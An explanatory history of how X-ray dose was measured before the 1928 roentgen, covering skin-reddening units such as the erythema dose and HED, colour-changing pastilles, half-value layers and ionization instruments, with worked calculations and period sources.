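# Measuring X-ray dose before the roentgen: skin reddening, pastilles, ionization chambers and the 1928 international unit

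## X-ray tubes, radiation hardness and the need for a dose

X-ray dosimetry measures how much X-radiation a person or object receives. X-rays are electromagnetic radiation, like light but far more energetic. They pass through flesh more easily than through bone, blacken photographic plates and make certain salts glow. Wilhelm Röntgen, a physicist at Würzburg, discovered them in November 1895, and about a year later a doctor in Vienna was using them to treat a patient. An international unit for the amount of radiation came only in 1928, with the roentgen, which is based on the electric charge that X-rays release in air. Until then, doctors relied on reddened skin, small discs that changed colour (pastilles), darkened photographic paper and various electrical instruments. *X-Strahlen, Radiometer und Hauteinheitsdosis* (Gleßmer-Junike, 2015), the fullest history of these methods, describes how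 nearly every new device came with its own unit.

### The gas tube and its drift

An early X-ray tube was a glass bulb containing two metal electrodes and a little leftover gas, usually air. An induction coil, which turns battery current into bursts of high voltage, put tens of thousands of volts across the electrodes. The tube needed the gas to carry a current. Background radiation always knocks electrons off a few gas molecules, leaving positively charged ions. The voltage drove these electrons towards the positive side of the tube, and they knocked more electrons loose on the way. The ions flew the other way and hit the negative electrode (the cathode), freeing more electrons from the metal and keeping the stream going. The electrons produced X-rays when they hit a metal target and stopped suddenly.

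A larger current through the tube makes the X-rays more intense, and a higher voltage makes them more penetrating. Penetrating rays are called "hard" and easily absorbed ones "soft". But in early tubes, both current and voltage depended on the gas pressure. With less gas in the bulb, fewer ions carried the current and the coil had to build up a higher voltage to drive it, so the beam was weaker and harder. More gas had the opposite effect.

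The gas pressure in a tube changed with use. ORAU's *X-Ray and Gas Discharge Tubes*, a guide to historical tubes in the Oak Ridge Associated Universities collection, describes changes in both directions. Over the life of a tube, the glass and metal absorbed gas and the tube hardened. During a single session, the metal parts warmed up and gave off gas, which softened the tube again, at least for a while. Operators had no simple way to measure the pressure, so they watched the colour of the glow. Apple green on the glass was good, while blue or purple meant too much gas. If a tube had become too hard, they heated it in an oven or over a flame. Better tubes had a regulator, often a side arm containing a chemical that released gas when current passed through it. Most of these remedies were temporary, because the tube reabsorbed the gas as it cooled.

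Electrical meters were of limited help. In *The skin dose of pelvic radiographs since 1896*, Kemerink, Kütterer and colleagues (2019) tried to estimate the doses of early X-ray pictures from published descriptions of how doctors took them. They found that a suitable meter for the tube current arrived only in 1904, and that early users could not properly measure the pulsed high voltage. Operators instead measured the longest spark that the voltage could drive through air, but two installations with the same spark length could still produce beams of different quality. A more reliable solution was the tube with a heated cathode, which William Coolidge introduced in 1913. The hot metal supplied the electrons, so the tube no longer depended on gas. Hessenbruch explains in *A short history of x-rays* that this made the quality of the rays much more stable.

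So ten minutes under a gas tube on Monday and ten minutes under the same tube on Friday could be quite different exposures.

Distance was another source of error. X-rays spread out from a small spot on the target, so at twice the distance the same rays cover four times the area, and each square centimetre of skin receives a quarter as much. Under this inverse-square law, intensity falls with the square of the distance from the source. Close to the tube, even a small movement changes the intensity considerably. If the skin is 10 cm from the target and the patient shifts 1 cm nearer, the intensity rises by 23 per cent, and at 5 cm it is four times what it was at 10 cm.

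### Burns, bald patches and the first treatments

X-ray injuries began almost at once. Early in 1896 two schoolmasters in Gothenburg built their own tube and each photographed a finger. About a week later both had a burn. *Pandora's Box* (Lindell, 2019), a history of radiation protection, takes this account from recollections that one of them published in 1934. It also reprints a Swedish newspaper report of August 1896 about a much worse case in Berlin, where experimenters had exposed a 17-year-old almost daily for four weeks. The exposures usually lasted 5 to 10 minutes, but longer when the experimenters wanted to watch his heart and diaphragm move, and the tube often touched his body. His face turned red and brown and peeled, hair fell out at his temples, and a plate-sized patch on his back lost its outer skin. According to the newspaper, neither he nor anyone assisting had noticed any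 sign of harm during the experiments.

People cannot feel X-rays, and the skin reacts only after days. A doctor who stopped when the skin turned red would be reacting to exposures from about a week before, and the patient would already have received further sessions that could not be undone. Doctors later made the reddening into a unit, the erythema dose, but it appeared too late to serve as a warning during treatment.

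The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* describes doctors who blamed the injuries on static electricity or unusually sensitive patients rather than the rays, and some who denied that there were any effects. If static electricity or patient sensitivity was the cause, there was little point in measuring the rays. But the Röntgen Society in London set up a committee on X-ray injuries in 1898. According to Mould (2016), in *Time-Line of the Evolution to the End of the 20th Century*, the committee's proposed survey had one list of medical questions and another of electrical ones. This was sensible, since nobody could yet say which features of an exposure did the damage.

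Meanwhile some doctors saw a use for the hair loss that had happened by accident in Berlin. In late November 1896 Leopold Freund, in Vienna, began irradiating a small girl to remove the hair from a large birthmark on her back. He gave her at least ten sessions, more than 22 hours in all, and the hair fell out. Photographs taken 70 years later show a large scar and no hair.

The two cases also show why exposure time was not enough to compare doses. Four weeks of roughly daily sessions of 5 to 10 minutes add up to perhaps two and a half to five hours, or somewhat more with the longer chest sessions. Freund's patient was exposed for several times as long. But the tubes were different, and the distances and the hardness of the rays probably were too, so we cannot tell from the hours which patient received more radiation.

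Exposure time had been a good enough guide for taking pictures, because the operator could try again if the plate came out too pale, but mistakes in treatment were harder to correct. Most of the first patients had skin diseases, and doctors soon hoped to shrink tumours too, at a time when surgery was the main treatment for cancer. Gleßmer-Junike describes how the question changed from "how long?" to what "dose" the patient had received. The word came from pharmacy, where it meant a measured portion of medicine. For X-rays it at first meant an amount of radiation, usually the amount reaching the surface of the body.

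### Quality, quantity and the half-value layer

Doctors distinguished a beam's quality, or hardness, which was how well it penetrated, from its quantity, which was the amount of radiation. For X-ray photographs, quality mattered most, since a hip calls for harder rays than a hand. Treatment depended on both, because two beams that deliver the same energy to the skin can deliver very different amounts to a tumour several centimetres down.

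The most convenient gauge of hardness was the doctor's own hand. Held between the tube and a fluorescent screen, it showed black bones if the rays were very soft and pale grey, transparent ones if they were hard. Doctors who used this method risked losing the hand. In 1905 Theodor Schilling, a Bavarian doctor, offered a substitute made from a hand skeleton in a glove filled with wax. Three other instruments used metal instead. With those of Louis Benoist and Arthur Wehnelt, the user found the thickness of aluminium that let through as much radiation as a thin sheet of silver. Bernhard Walter's had eight platinum discs, each twice as thick as the one before, and the user counted how many the rays visibly penetrated.

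The readings of such gauges were numbers on a private scale. Theophil Christen, a Swiss doctor who had first trained in mathematics and physics, wanted a physical measure that anyone could reproduce, and in 1910 he proposed the half-value layer: the thickness of a stated material that cuts the intensity of a beam to half. He chose distilled water as the material because Georg Perthes had shown that most soft tissue is about as transparent to X-rays as water. (Perthes had X-rayed samples of tissue surrounded by water. Where the two were equally transparent, the tissue vanished from the picture. Lung and fat, which let more through, did not.)

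Take Christen's own example, a beam with a half-value layer of 1.5 cm of water. After 1.5 cm, half the intensity is left, after 3 cm a quarter, after 4.5 cm an eighth. In general, if *h* is the half-value layer and *I*₀ the intensity at the surface, the intensity at depth *x* is

*I* = *I*₀ × (1/2)^(*x*/*h*).

Now compare a softer beam with a half-value layer of 0.6 cm. By 3 cm it has gone through five halvings, and only about 3 per cent is left, against 25 per cent for the harder beam. If both have the same intensity at the skin, the tissue at 3 cm sits in a beam eight times as strong in one case as in the other. (The sum leaves out the spreading of the beam with distance and the rays that tissue scatters.)

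Real beams did not follow the formula exactly, because a tube gives off a mixture of soft and hard rays. By 1897 Röntgen had found that a beam becomes harder as it passes through sheets of metal, because the first sheets remove the softest part. The second half-value layer of a mixed beam is therefore thicker than the first. Christen at first treated the rays as uniform enough for practical purposes. He dropped this assumption after debating it with the engineer Friedrich Dessauer, and in 1915 he proposed the ratio of the second half-value layer to the first as a measure of how mixed a beam was.

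The half-value layer remained in use, though with metals in place of water. Kemerink's *Characteristics of a first generation x ray system* reports it for a surviving coil and tube from about 1896. Running off an 8-volt battery, the set reached a peak of 73,000 volts, and 0.56 mm of aluminium halved the intensity of its beam.

### Charge released in air

X-rays ionize air, as the electrons inside the tube ionize the gas there. The rays knock electrons off molecules, leaving charged particles that make the air conduct electricity. In February 1896 Benoist and Dragomir Hurmuzescu told the Academy of Sciences in Paris that X-rays immediately discharged an electroscope, a device in which thin metal leaves stand apart while they hold a charge. Jean Perrin attributed the effect to positive and negative ions. Röntgen had seen the discharge earlier but held the result back until he could check it.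 In March he added that more intense rays cause a faster discharge.

Because stronger rays free more charge, one can measure the radiation by collecting the charge from a known volume of air. Perrin also found that ionization depends on the pressure and temperature of the gas, so a proper unit has to fix both.

Physicists of the time counted charge in electrostatic units (e.s.u.). Two small bodies that each carry 1 e.s.u., placed 1 cm apart in a vacuum, repel each other with a force of one dyne, about the weight of a milligram. In modern terms, 1 e.s.u. is about 3.34 × 10⁻¹⁰ coulomb, or the charge of some two billion electrons. This charge is so small that measuring it takes a sensitive instrument and some care.

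### Instruments by doctors, for doctors

The physics needed to measure X-rays electrically was thus known within months of their discovery. But Gleßmer-Junike finds that physicists' instruments, most of them built for work on radioactivity, saw little or no use in treatment, because many of the doctors who would have had to operate them thought them too complicated.

Doctors built most of the early dose meters themselves. Vienna's general hospital alone produced four of the inventors: Freund, Guido Holzknecht, Robert Kienböck and Gottwald Schwarz. What they wanted was something quick and cheap to read in a busy clinic, and they would give up a good deal of exactness to get it. (Holzknecht had reasons of his own to care about dose. By 1913 he had already had parts of his hands amputated, and the radiation damage killed him in 1931.)

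A dispute over a hardness meter shows the difference in outlook. Heinz Bauer, an engineer, had built a gauge that estimated hardness from the voltage on the tube, so that a doctor could read it from a safe distance during the exposure. Walter, a physicist in Hamburg, tested it in 1911. He found that it usually worked well with an induction coil, but that with high-voltage rectifiers it was often unsatisfactory and in many cases failed completely. Anyone using it for dosing would have to recalibrate it for every setting of the equipment. Holzknecht replied that Walter had tested it for exact measurement, whereas doctors needed a rough check that the tube was working properly, and for that it was very useful. Walter conceded that the meter was more convenient than the older gauges and safer for the person reading it. Both men had a point, because a rough check could reveal that a tube was drifting,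 but a doctor in another city could not use it to learn how much radiation a patient had received.

Christen fared worse with his definition of dose. In 1910 he argued that only the energy that stays in the tissue can affect it. (The physicist Küstner later put it more bluntly: if rays could pass straight through and still do something, one would have a perpetual motion machine.) If energy *E*₁ enters a piece of tissue of volume *V* and *E*₂ leaves it, Christen's effective dose is

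*D* = *ρ* (*E*₁ − *E*₂) / *V*,

where *ρ* stands for how sensitive that tissue is to X-rays. This is much closer to the modern idea of dose than anything a clinic then used. But no doctor could measure *E*₁ and *E*₂ inside a patient, Christen's method of calculating the dose looked too laborious, and hardly anyone took it up. Many doctors relied instead, for more than two decades, on a correlation that Kienböck had proposed in 1900, between the effect of the rays on a photographic plate or fluorescent screen and their effect on the skin.

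## Skin reddening as a unit of dose

The skin reaction in Kienböck's correlation was already called erythema, which means redness. In 1897 Paul Richer and Albert Londe described "radiographic erythema" of the hands to the Academy of Sciences in Paris, and doctors writing in German and English adopted the term. Erythema was the mildest and most frequent X-ray injury. It sometimes affected people who had only come to have a picture taken, because a single exposure often lasted well over 15 minutes.

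A doctor could use this injury to define a unit of dose. He irradiated skin with the tube at fixed settings and a fixed distance, waited a few weeks, and noted the shortest exposure that had reddened it. That exposure counted as one erythema dose, and later patients could receive the same amount or a fraction of it. The delay made redness useless as a warning, but it was only an inconvenience when defining a unit, provided the tube's output did not drift in the meantime. The method also assumed that different people's skin reacted alike and that doctors agreed on what counted as reddened.

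### What X-rays do to skin

Skin can redden more than once after a large exposure. The International Commission on Radiological Protection's review *Early and Late Effects of Radiation in Normal Tissues and Organs* (2012) describes an early flush within hours, when small blood vessels become leaky. The main reddening begins after about ten days. Very high doses can cause a third, bluish redness at eight to ten weeks, because the deeper skin is short of blood.

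Doctors measured dose by the main reddening, which starts with damage to the basal layer, the lowest part of the outer skin. In most places this layer lies 0.02 to 0.1 mm below the surface. Its cells divide to replace those that wear off at the surface. After irradiation the basal cells gradually die, and the inflammation that follows turns the skin red. The outer skin takes four to six weeks to renew itself, so the loss shows slowly. Browning comes later, as pigment cells respond to the injury by making more melanin, much as they do after sunburn.

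The modern unit of absorbed dose is the gray (Gy), which is one joule of energy per kilogram of tissue. For a single exposure, ICRP gives these approximate thresholds:

| Effect | Threshold | Onset |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early flush | 2 Gy | 2–24 hours |
| Temporary hair loss | 3 Gy | about 3 weeks |
| Main reddening | 6 Gy | about 1½ weeks |
| Permanent hair loss | 7 Gy | about 3 weeks |
| Peeling with raw, weeping skin | 18 Gy | about 4 weeks |
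| Open ulcers | 24 Gy | more than 6 weeks |

The threshold here is the dose at which roughly one person in a hundred shows the effect, so a dose that reddens most people is higher. The figures are still in use. *Radiation‐Induced Cutaneous Tissue Reactions in Neurointerventional Procedures* (Badawy, Balasim and colleagues, 2026) compared them with injuries from X-ray-guided operations on the blood vessels of the brain and spine. Most of the reported injuries were hair loss, and they clustered around the 3 Gy threshold, but one patient with diabetes lost hair after only about 1.5 Gy.

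Doctors knew early on that skin could react to X-rays in more than one way. Holzknecht (1903), in *Die Röntgeno-therapeutische Vorreaktion*, described an inflammation that occasionally followed irradiation and insisted that it was distinct from the familiar X-ray dermatitis. The dermatitis took one to four weeks to appear, and its severity depended on the dose absorbed. His "pre-reaction" was probably the early flush, which can appear at a third of the dose needed for the main reddening. Anyone using redness as a unit of dose therefore had to distinguish the two.

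### Kienböck's experiments of 1900

When Kienböck took up the subject, some doctors still blamed electricity for the damage. They suspected discharges from the tube, or electric waves or the electric field around it.

Kienböck irradiated both rabbits and people with softer and harder tubes. The soft tubes caused dermatitis with extensive hair loss, and the hard tubes caused no hair loss. This counts against the electrical theories, because a hard tube runs at a higher voltage, so any discharges and fields around it should, if anything, have been stronger. Kienböck concluded that the reaction depended on the quantity of X-rays reaching the skin and also on the penetrating power of the tube. His correlation between skin, screen and plate came from these experiments.

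Kienböck could not separate quantity from hardness. In a gas tube the two change together, so his harder beams were also weaker. Later experience suggests that his hard beams spared the hair because they were weak. In 1931 Portmann, in *A Discussion of the Methods Used for Measuring Roentgen-Ray Applied Intensity*, reported that hard rays make hair fall out at about half the amount that reddens skin. Softer rays need a much larger amount, and the softest do not remove hair at all, presumably because too few of them reach the roots. So at equal quantities, Kienböck's hard tubes should have removed hair better than his soft ones.

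He also studied how much people differ, because a unit based on skin reddening depended on their reacting alike. He found that sensitivity fell with age and varied over the body, with the mucous membranes most sensitive and the skin of the trunk least. Otherwise he thought individual differences hardly worth mentioning. He had never come across a patient with an extreme sensitivity to X-rays, and he inferred that such patients could scarcely exist. Holzknecht soon agreed. Not having met such a patient was weak evidence, but the conclusion gave doctors a reason to treat skin as a standard material.

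### Normal dose, maximum dose, erythema dose

For years doctors used the skin reaction as a reference without agreeing on what to call it. Kienböck spoke of a "normal dose", given by a "normal exposure". French doctors preferred "maximum dose". The German doctor H. E. Schmidt introduced "erythema dose", at least in Germany, and that name lasted.

Kienböck tried to sort out the vocabulary in an article of 1912–13. He accepted all three terms as names for one idea, but distinguished small, medium and large normal doses for skin of different sensitivity. "Erythema dose" by itself usually meant the medium dose, which could not be expected to produce erythema every time. He also equated the medium dose with the French maximum dose and with the dose that causes hair loss.

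The French dose was supposed to remove scalp hair without any reddening. Schmidt, in Germany, used the same French pastille and the same reference colour, Tint B, but expected the skin to turn more or less red. Present-day thresholds are 3 Gy for temporary hair loss and 6 Gy for the main reddening, although the two doses would have been closer together with the soft beams of the time.

None of these names came with a statement of the conditions under which the dose had to be given. Later definitions were more specific, but not always more helpful. Portmann quotes one that set the erythema dose at the amount producing a faint reddening or bronzing in 80 per cent of patients within ten to twenty days, and no visible effect in "the other 10 per cent". (Those figures leave a tenth of the patients unaccounted for. Portmann goes on to argue from a failure rate of a fifth, so the 10 is probably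 a misprint for 20.)

Defining the dose by a percentage allows for variation between people, but the definition takes many patients to apply. If a doctor gives ten people the dose that reddens eight in ten patients on average, exactly eight of them will redden only about 30 percent of the time. If six redden, he cannot tell whether the dose was too low or the patients were unusually resistant. Portmann similarly complained that when the skin did not react as expected, one had to doubt either the machine's settings or the skin as a standard.

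He quotes another definition, in which an erythema dose was either the amount that makes scalp hair fall out in three weeks or the amount that clearly reddens a sensitive area of a young blonde's skin in five to seven days. These two amounts are not necessarily the same, and the reddening had to appear in about half the time that the percentage definition allowed. Neither definition specified the hardness of the rays.

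### Why harder beams needed a larger dose

Kienböck had suggested in 1900 that the hardness of the rays might affect the skin's reaction, but hardly anyone followed this up for more than ten years. By then doctors could deliberately change the hardness by raising the voltage or putting a metal filter in the beam. The filter removed the softest rays, which would have reached the skin but not a deep tumour.

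In 1911 the gynaecologist Carl Joseph Gauss reported that with filtered rays he could exceed the usual erythema dose, measured by Kienböck's photographic method, without reddening the skin. Other doctors took up the question, and some experimented on themselves. Schmidt found that Tint B matched the erythema dose only for medium-soft rays. The same colour corresponded to a stronger skin reaction with softer rays and a weaker one with harder rays. After aluminium filters became usual, Kienböck raised his average maximum dose from 10 units on his photographic scale to between 40 and 60.

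The main reason is that hard rays leave less of their energy near the surface. Take again the two beams with half-value layers of 0.6 cm and 1.5 cm of water. The first millimetre of tissue removes about 11 per cent of the softer beam and 4.5 per cent of the harder one. To leave the same energy in that millimetre, the harder beam has to bring about 2.4 times as much radiation to the skin. (The sum treats everything removed from the beam as absorbed on the spot, and it ignores rays that scatter back from deeper tissue.)

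The measuring materials contributed too, because the silver in photographic paper and the barium and platinum in a pastille do not absorb hard and soft rays in the same proportions as skin does. A change in the beam therefore changed the reading and the skin reaction by different amounts, so Kienböck's fourfold to sixfold increase need not mean that the skin could tolerate four to six times as much energy.

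An erythema dose was valid for only one quality of radiation, so a doctor who changed the filter had to determine the dose again by testing it on someone's skin.

### Seitz and Wintz define the HED

Ludwig Seitz and Hermann Wintz, of the women's clinic at Erlangen, made the most influential attempt to turn skin reddening into a reliable standard of dose. They were known for giving very high doses in a single sitting, which left little room for error. They recognised that a biological reaction can measure dose only if its strength does not vary much, and in 1920 they published a systematic study of whether skin reddening was constant enough.

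The result could vary with the patient, the region of skin, and the intensity and hardness of the beam. Seitz and Wintz varied these four factors one at a time. They sorted the reactions into categories and compared them with Iontoquantimeter readings taken during the irradiation. Béla Szilard had designed this instrument to measure ionization, but Seitz and Wintz used a heavily modified version with a different chamber and scale.

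They found that the reaction of healthy skin varied by only about 10 to 15 per cent, and they attributed abnormally strong reactions to disease of the skin or of the body as a whole. They concluded that skin was a suitable test object and the erythema dose a practical standard.

They then defined the *Hauteinheitsdosis*, or unit skin dose, usually shortened to HED. It was the dose of hard radiation that produced

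- reddening soon after the irradiation,
- a slight light-brown discoloration three weeks later, and
- distinct tanning of the irradiated patch after six weeks.

On their instrument this took 35 "sector units", the divisions of its scale, and they called that amount 100 per cent.

The figure of 35 came with a long list of conditions. The tube was a self-hardening one with a target cooled by boiling water, running at 2.5 milliamperes with a hardness reading of 76. A "Symmetrie" generator supplied it, with an interrupter that broke the current 2,400 times a minute. The filter was 0.5 mm of zinc, and the target was 25 cm from the skin. At this distance, moving the patient 1 cm closer raises the intensity by more than 8 per cent, nearly as much as the variation that Seitz and Wintz found in skin.

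A sequence of three changes over six weeks was a better definition than "more or less strong" redness. Doctors could check the first redness against the later browning, since a passing flush alone would not satisfy the definition. But "soon after" is vague for a reaction whose main phase begins at about ten days, and whoever looked at the patch still had to judge what counted as "slight" or "distinct".

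### The case for a biological unit

Seitz and Wintz knew that more exact physical methods existed, but they preferred the skin because it was easier to use in a clinic. Skin also limited the dose in most treatments, since the rays had to pass through it to reach deeper tissue. A doctor who expressed the dose in terms of skin could see directly how close he was to harming it.

They wrote that another investigator with a differently calibrated instrument could not use their values, because the readings were not comparable. They presented this as a limitation, but it was also an argument for a unit based on skin. A clinic in Berlin could not simply give 35 sector units, but it could irradiate some skin, look for the same reddening and browning, and mark its own instrument at the point where they occurred. If skin is much the same in Berlin and Erlangen, the two clinics then share a unit without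 sharing an instrument. This was a sensible proposal in 1920, when there was no common electrical standard for X-rays.

Whether it worked depended on how consistently doctors in different cities judged a "slight" brown, which the Erlangen study had not tested. Its figure of 10 to 15 per cent described differences between patients at one clinic, where the same people judged the patches and all the readings came from the same instrument. Later surveys of clinics found much larger differences between doctors in different cities.

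The figure for patients is plausible. ICRP describes differences in skin sensitivity by age and body site as relatively small, though some treatment centres reduce the dose by up to 10 per cent for aged or weathered skin. It finds no evidence that the patient's sex matters. But Seitz and Wintz attributed the strong reactions to illness, and a doctor could not always know beforehand which patients had an illness that would cause one. The diabetic patient who lost hair at half the usual threshold would have been outside their range, though clinics also treat patients like this one.

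Using an ionization instrument to show that skin is reliable is also somewhat circular, since an instrument steady enough to detect a 10 per cent difference between patients could presumably have measured the dose directly. The best answer is that the instrument only had to stay steady in one building for the length of the study, whereas a unit has to mean the same thing everywhere. Even so, the HED depended on the instrument more than its name suggests. A dose of 50 per cent meant half the instrument's reading, or 17.5 sector units. It could not mean half the redness because, as Portmann pointed out, an amount below the erythema dose produces no visible redness.

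The HED was also a poor guide for doctors who divided treatment into several sittings. It described a single irradiation, which suited Seitz and Wintz's own way of working. Cells repair part of the damage between exposures, so two half-doses a week apart harm the skin less than one whole dose. ICRP reports that spreading the radiation over one to three weeks raises the dose needed for injury.

Portmann thought it was a mistake to measure dose by skin reddening. He argued that the redness a doctor sees depends on the doctor's colour vision and the day he looks, as well as on the patient's complexion, age and blood vessels. The doctor can also learn little from it about a tumour, which is a different kind of tissue and receives weaker rays of a different hardness. Portmann compared measuring X-rays by their biological effects to judging the heat of a flame by how brown a steak has become.

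He also objected to replacements for human skin. Other researchers had proposed germinating beans, the eggs of a parasitic worm and the eggs of fruit flies, which spared patients and could be irradiated in large numbers. Portmann's clinic had some experience with all three and found the flies the most practical, but only in a laboratory. The flies needed careful feeding, fell ill, and laid eggs that did not always mature normally, so it was sometimes hard to tell which effects the radiation had caused.

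He thought doctors had to know how much radiation the skin could stand. But he wanted them to state that limit as a number of physical units, given within a stated time and with a stated quality of radiation, and to treat even that number as an average.

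## Pastilles that changed colour under X-rays

Skin reacted too late to guide a treatment in progress. From 1902 doctors could instead watch a pastille that changed colour during the exposure, and switch off the tube when it matched a reference colour. The inventors still based their reference colours on how patients' skin and hair reacted weeks later.

### Holzknecht's chromoradiometer

Cathode rays, the streams of electrons inside a gas tube, can colour certain salts. The physicist Eugen Goldstein described these "after-colours" in 1894. Some researchers denied that X-rays could produce them too, but Holzknecht thought those researchers had used too little radiation. In 1902 he built a dose meter that used this effect and called it the chromoradiometer.

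Holzknecht's pastille was about 5 mm high and was made of a salt in a transparent binder. The doctor laid it on the skin beside the area under treatment, or on the lead sheet that protected the surrounding skin, so that it received about as much radiation as the patient. The pastille gradually turned green, and the doctor compared it with a scale of fixed colours. Holzknecht chose his unit, the H, so that 3 H caused a slight reaction on the skin of the face. He argued that it did not matter which tube the doctor used or how far away it stood, as long as the pastille reached the right colour.

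Holzknecht never published the recipe, perhaps to stop others from copying it, and later accounts disagree about the ingredients. A French analysis of 1906 reportedly found 99.77 per cent potassium sulphate, held together with copal varnish. The physicist Otto Glasser later gave the ingredients as potassium chloride and sodium carbonate. Both may be right, since Holzknecht mentioned a third version of the instrument in 1910 and could have changed the salt. A rival would have had trouble guessing the mixture, because salts could colour differently when combined. Holzknecht reported that pure sodium sulphate did not colour and sodium chloride turned only a faint yellow, but that the two melted together turned violet-pink.

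He acknowledged some of the scale's faults in October 1902, when he told the medical society in Vienna that it worked best between 4 and 12 H. Towards the top, he could only distinguish steps of 4 H, and below 4 H the reference colours did not quite match some of the pastilles. The facial reaction that defined the unit, at 3 H, was therefore in a weak part of the scale.

The pastille also kept changing colour after the tube was switched off. Kienböck warned that it grew greener for several minutes, or for about half an hour after a strong exposure, and could reach twice the correct reading. Daylight then removed the colour, so a pastille could not be used to add up doses given on different days.

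Even so, radiation injuries at Holzknecht's institute fell significantly with this method, according to the German Röntgen Museum's *Radiometer according to Dr. Guido Holzknecht*. The chromoradiometer was on sale for less than eight years because the pastilles were difficult to make. Graham called the device expensive and hard to obtain in *The Treatment of Ringworm. Sycosis and Alopecia Areata, by the X Rays*, a Scottish doctor's thesis of about 1910.

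### Sabouraud and Noiré's single tint

Raymond Sabouraud and Henri Noiré, who treated ringworm in Paris, found a more convenient material. In 1904 they cut small discs from an ordinary fluorescent screen coated with barium platinocyanide. The physicist Paul Villard had noticed in 1898 that X-rays discoloured this compound.

The colour of this salt depends on the water in its crystals. The University of Sheffield's *Barium tetracyanoplatinate* gives its formula as BaPt(CN)₄·4H₂O, or four molecules of water for each barium atom. X-rays appear to drive out some of the water, and the salt goes from bright green through yellow to deep orange or brown. Left alone, it takes up water again and turns back towards green, especially in the light. Heat can also drive out the water, so doctors had to keep their pastilles away from the hot glass of the tube as well as from daylight. A related salt, magnesium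 platinocyanide, forms red crystals with seven molecules of water. According to Atomistry's *Magnesium Platinocyanide*, it loses two of them at 30 to 40 °C and becomes yellowish green.

Sabouraud and Noiré painted their reference colour, Tint B, in watercolour, copying the disc's colour after a session just long enough to remove all the hair from a patch of scalp without inflaming the skin or causing permanent baldness. They equated Tint B with 5 H. Tint A was the colour of an unexposed disc. The set Graham used was a pocket book with 24 discs and one square of each tint. It had no tints between A and B, so a doctor who wanted a smaller or larger dose had to judge it by eye.

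### The half-distance rule

The doctor fixed the disc halfway between the skin and the tube's target, on a metal backing and under black paper. By the inverse-square law, it received four times as much radiation there as the skin did. Knox explains in the British textbook *Radiography, X-Ray Therapeutics and Radium Therapy* (1916) that the pastilles were not very sensitive and needed the extra radiation to change colour clearly.

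The rule made the dose depend heavily on where the pastille was. Suppose it is at distance *p* from the target and the skin is at distance *s*. A pastille that has reached Tint B has received a fixed amount of radiation, and the skin has received (*p*/*s*)² times that amount. At the halfway point this is a quarter, which is the intended dose. For any other position,

skin dose ÷ intended dose = (2*p*/*s*)².

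With the skin at 15 cm, the pastille belongs at 7.5 cm. If the doctor fixes it at 8.5 cm by mistake, it colours more slowly, so he leaves the tube on longer and the skin receives 28 per cent more than the intended dose, since (17/15)² = 1.28. At 6.5 cm, the skin receives 25 per cent too little. If the pastille is in the right place but the patient moves 1 cm closer, the skin receives only 15 per cent too much.

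In an appendix to Lovibond's *Light and Colour Theories, and their relation to light and colour standardization* (1915), Dudley Corbett, a doctor who had tested the pastille in detail, estimated how much error in the dose was acceptable. Four-fifths of the Tint B dose almost always removed the hair, and six-fifths was nearly the limit of safety for unfiltered rays. By the formula above, placing the pastille only 7 mm too far from the target would raise the skin dose to six-fifths. Swanson (1915), in *Technique of X-Ray in Dermatology*, accordingly told his colleagues in Atlanta to place the pastille exactly 7.5 cm from the target.

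Hans Meyer, a doctor in Kiel, used the same effect on purpose. He always exposed the pastille until it reached Tint B and kept the skin at the same distance, but moved the pastille to change the dose. With the skin at 15 cm and the pastille at 5.3 cm, the skin received half the usual dose.

### Treating a scalp for ringworm

Ringworm of the scalp is a fungal infection that mostly affects children, and in the early twentieth century it could keep them out of school for a long time. Ointments did not reach the fungus in the hair roots, and infected hairs broke when doctors pulled them. X-rays made the hair fall out with the fungus still alive on it.

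*Treatment of Ringworm of the Scalp by Means of the X-Rays* (1908) describes the procedure step by step. After the hair was cut short, the doctor circled the infected patches in blue pencil. The tube sat in a shield, with a lead-glass cylinder fitted over its single opening. The child's head rested against the end of the cylinder, seven inches (about 18 cm) from the source of the rays, with a Sabouraud pastille halfway between the source and the head. The doctor ran the tube until the pastille turned from green to the standard yellow, which usually took 15 to 20 minutes. Graham found that young patients often fell asleep.

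Knox wanted the doctor to check the pastille after four minutes, and at least three times during a ten-minute exposure, because tubes had sometimes delivered a full dose in less than half the expected time. If a tube took eight minutes to turn the pastille to Tint B, another two minutes of exposure would eventually redden the skin.

Many children had ringworm all over the scalp. In these cases the doctor divided the scalp into eight to ten areas, each three to four inches across, and treated them one after another, which took between two and a half and four hours. Skin where two areas overlapped received a double dose, but any gap between areas left infected hair behind.

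In 1909 Adamson, building on work by Kienböck, described a way to use the overlap. He gave five exposures, each to Tint B, aimed at points five inches apart. Between these points the rays arrived at a slant and from farther away, so each exposure delivered only part of a dose there. Together these parts added up to roughly one whole dose.

The hair fell out 14 to 18 days after treatment and began to grow back about two months later. The dose still had to be adjusted for the patient. Graham found Tint B sufficient for fair-haired children, but he went slightly beyond it for dark, coarse hair and gave a quarter to a half more for men's beards.

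Doctors also disagreed about whether to give the whole dose at once. *Dermatology* (1905), a review of recent work, quotes one doctor who insisted on a single exposure and another who preferred two or three smaller ones a day or two apart. The 1908 article describes a single measured dose as the only safe method.

### Bordier's and Hampson's scales

Henri Bordier of Lyon used the same salt soon after Sabouraud and Noiré, but wanted a scale that also covered stronger reactions. He embedded the salt in collodion, a varnish-like film, and made it into squares 6.5 mm wide with a sticky underside. The doctor stuck one to the patient's skin. He compared its colour with squares of coloured paper on cards. Each paper square had a hole the size of the pastille, so that the reference colour surrounded the pastille. The cards also listed the expected reaction and how long it would take to appear.

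Besides a weaker Tint 0, there were four numbered tints. This table combines Bordier's own descriptions with those in ORAU's *Dr. Bordier's Chromoradiomètre (ca. 1911-1920)*:

| Tint | Colour of pastille | Reaction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| I | Pale yellowish green | Hair loss after about 20 days, skin otherwise intact |
| II | Sulphur yellow | Redness, swelling and peeling, beginning after 12–15 days |
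| III | Gamboge, a deep yellow | Dermatitis |
| IV | Chestnut | Ulcers and dead tissue |

The dose that removed hair turned Sabouraud's pastille dark yellow but Bordier's only a pale yellowish green. Most of the difference presumably arose because Bordier's pastille sat on the skin, where it received a quarter as much radiation as Sabouraud's, which sat halfway between the tube and the skin. Bordier's method avoided the errors of the half-distance rule, but the doctor had to recognise a much smaller change of colour.

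Hampson's radiometer, sold in Britain from about 1910, was meant to make small changes readable. ORAU's *Dr. Hampson's Roentgen Radiometer (ca. 1910-1920)* describes a wheel with 25 graded tints, numbered 0 to 24. The doctor put a barium platinocyanide pastille in a window beside the wheel and turned the wheel until one of its tints matched the pastille. Number 16 was the same as Tint B.

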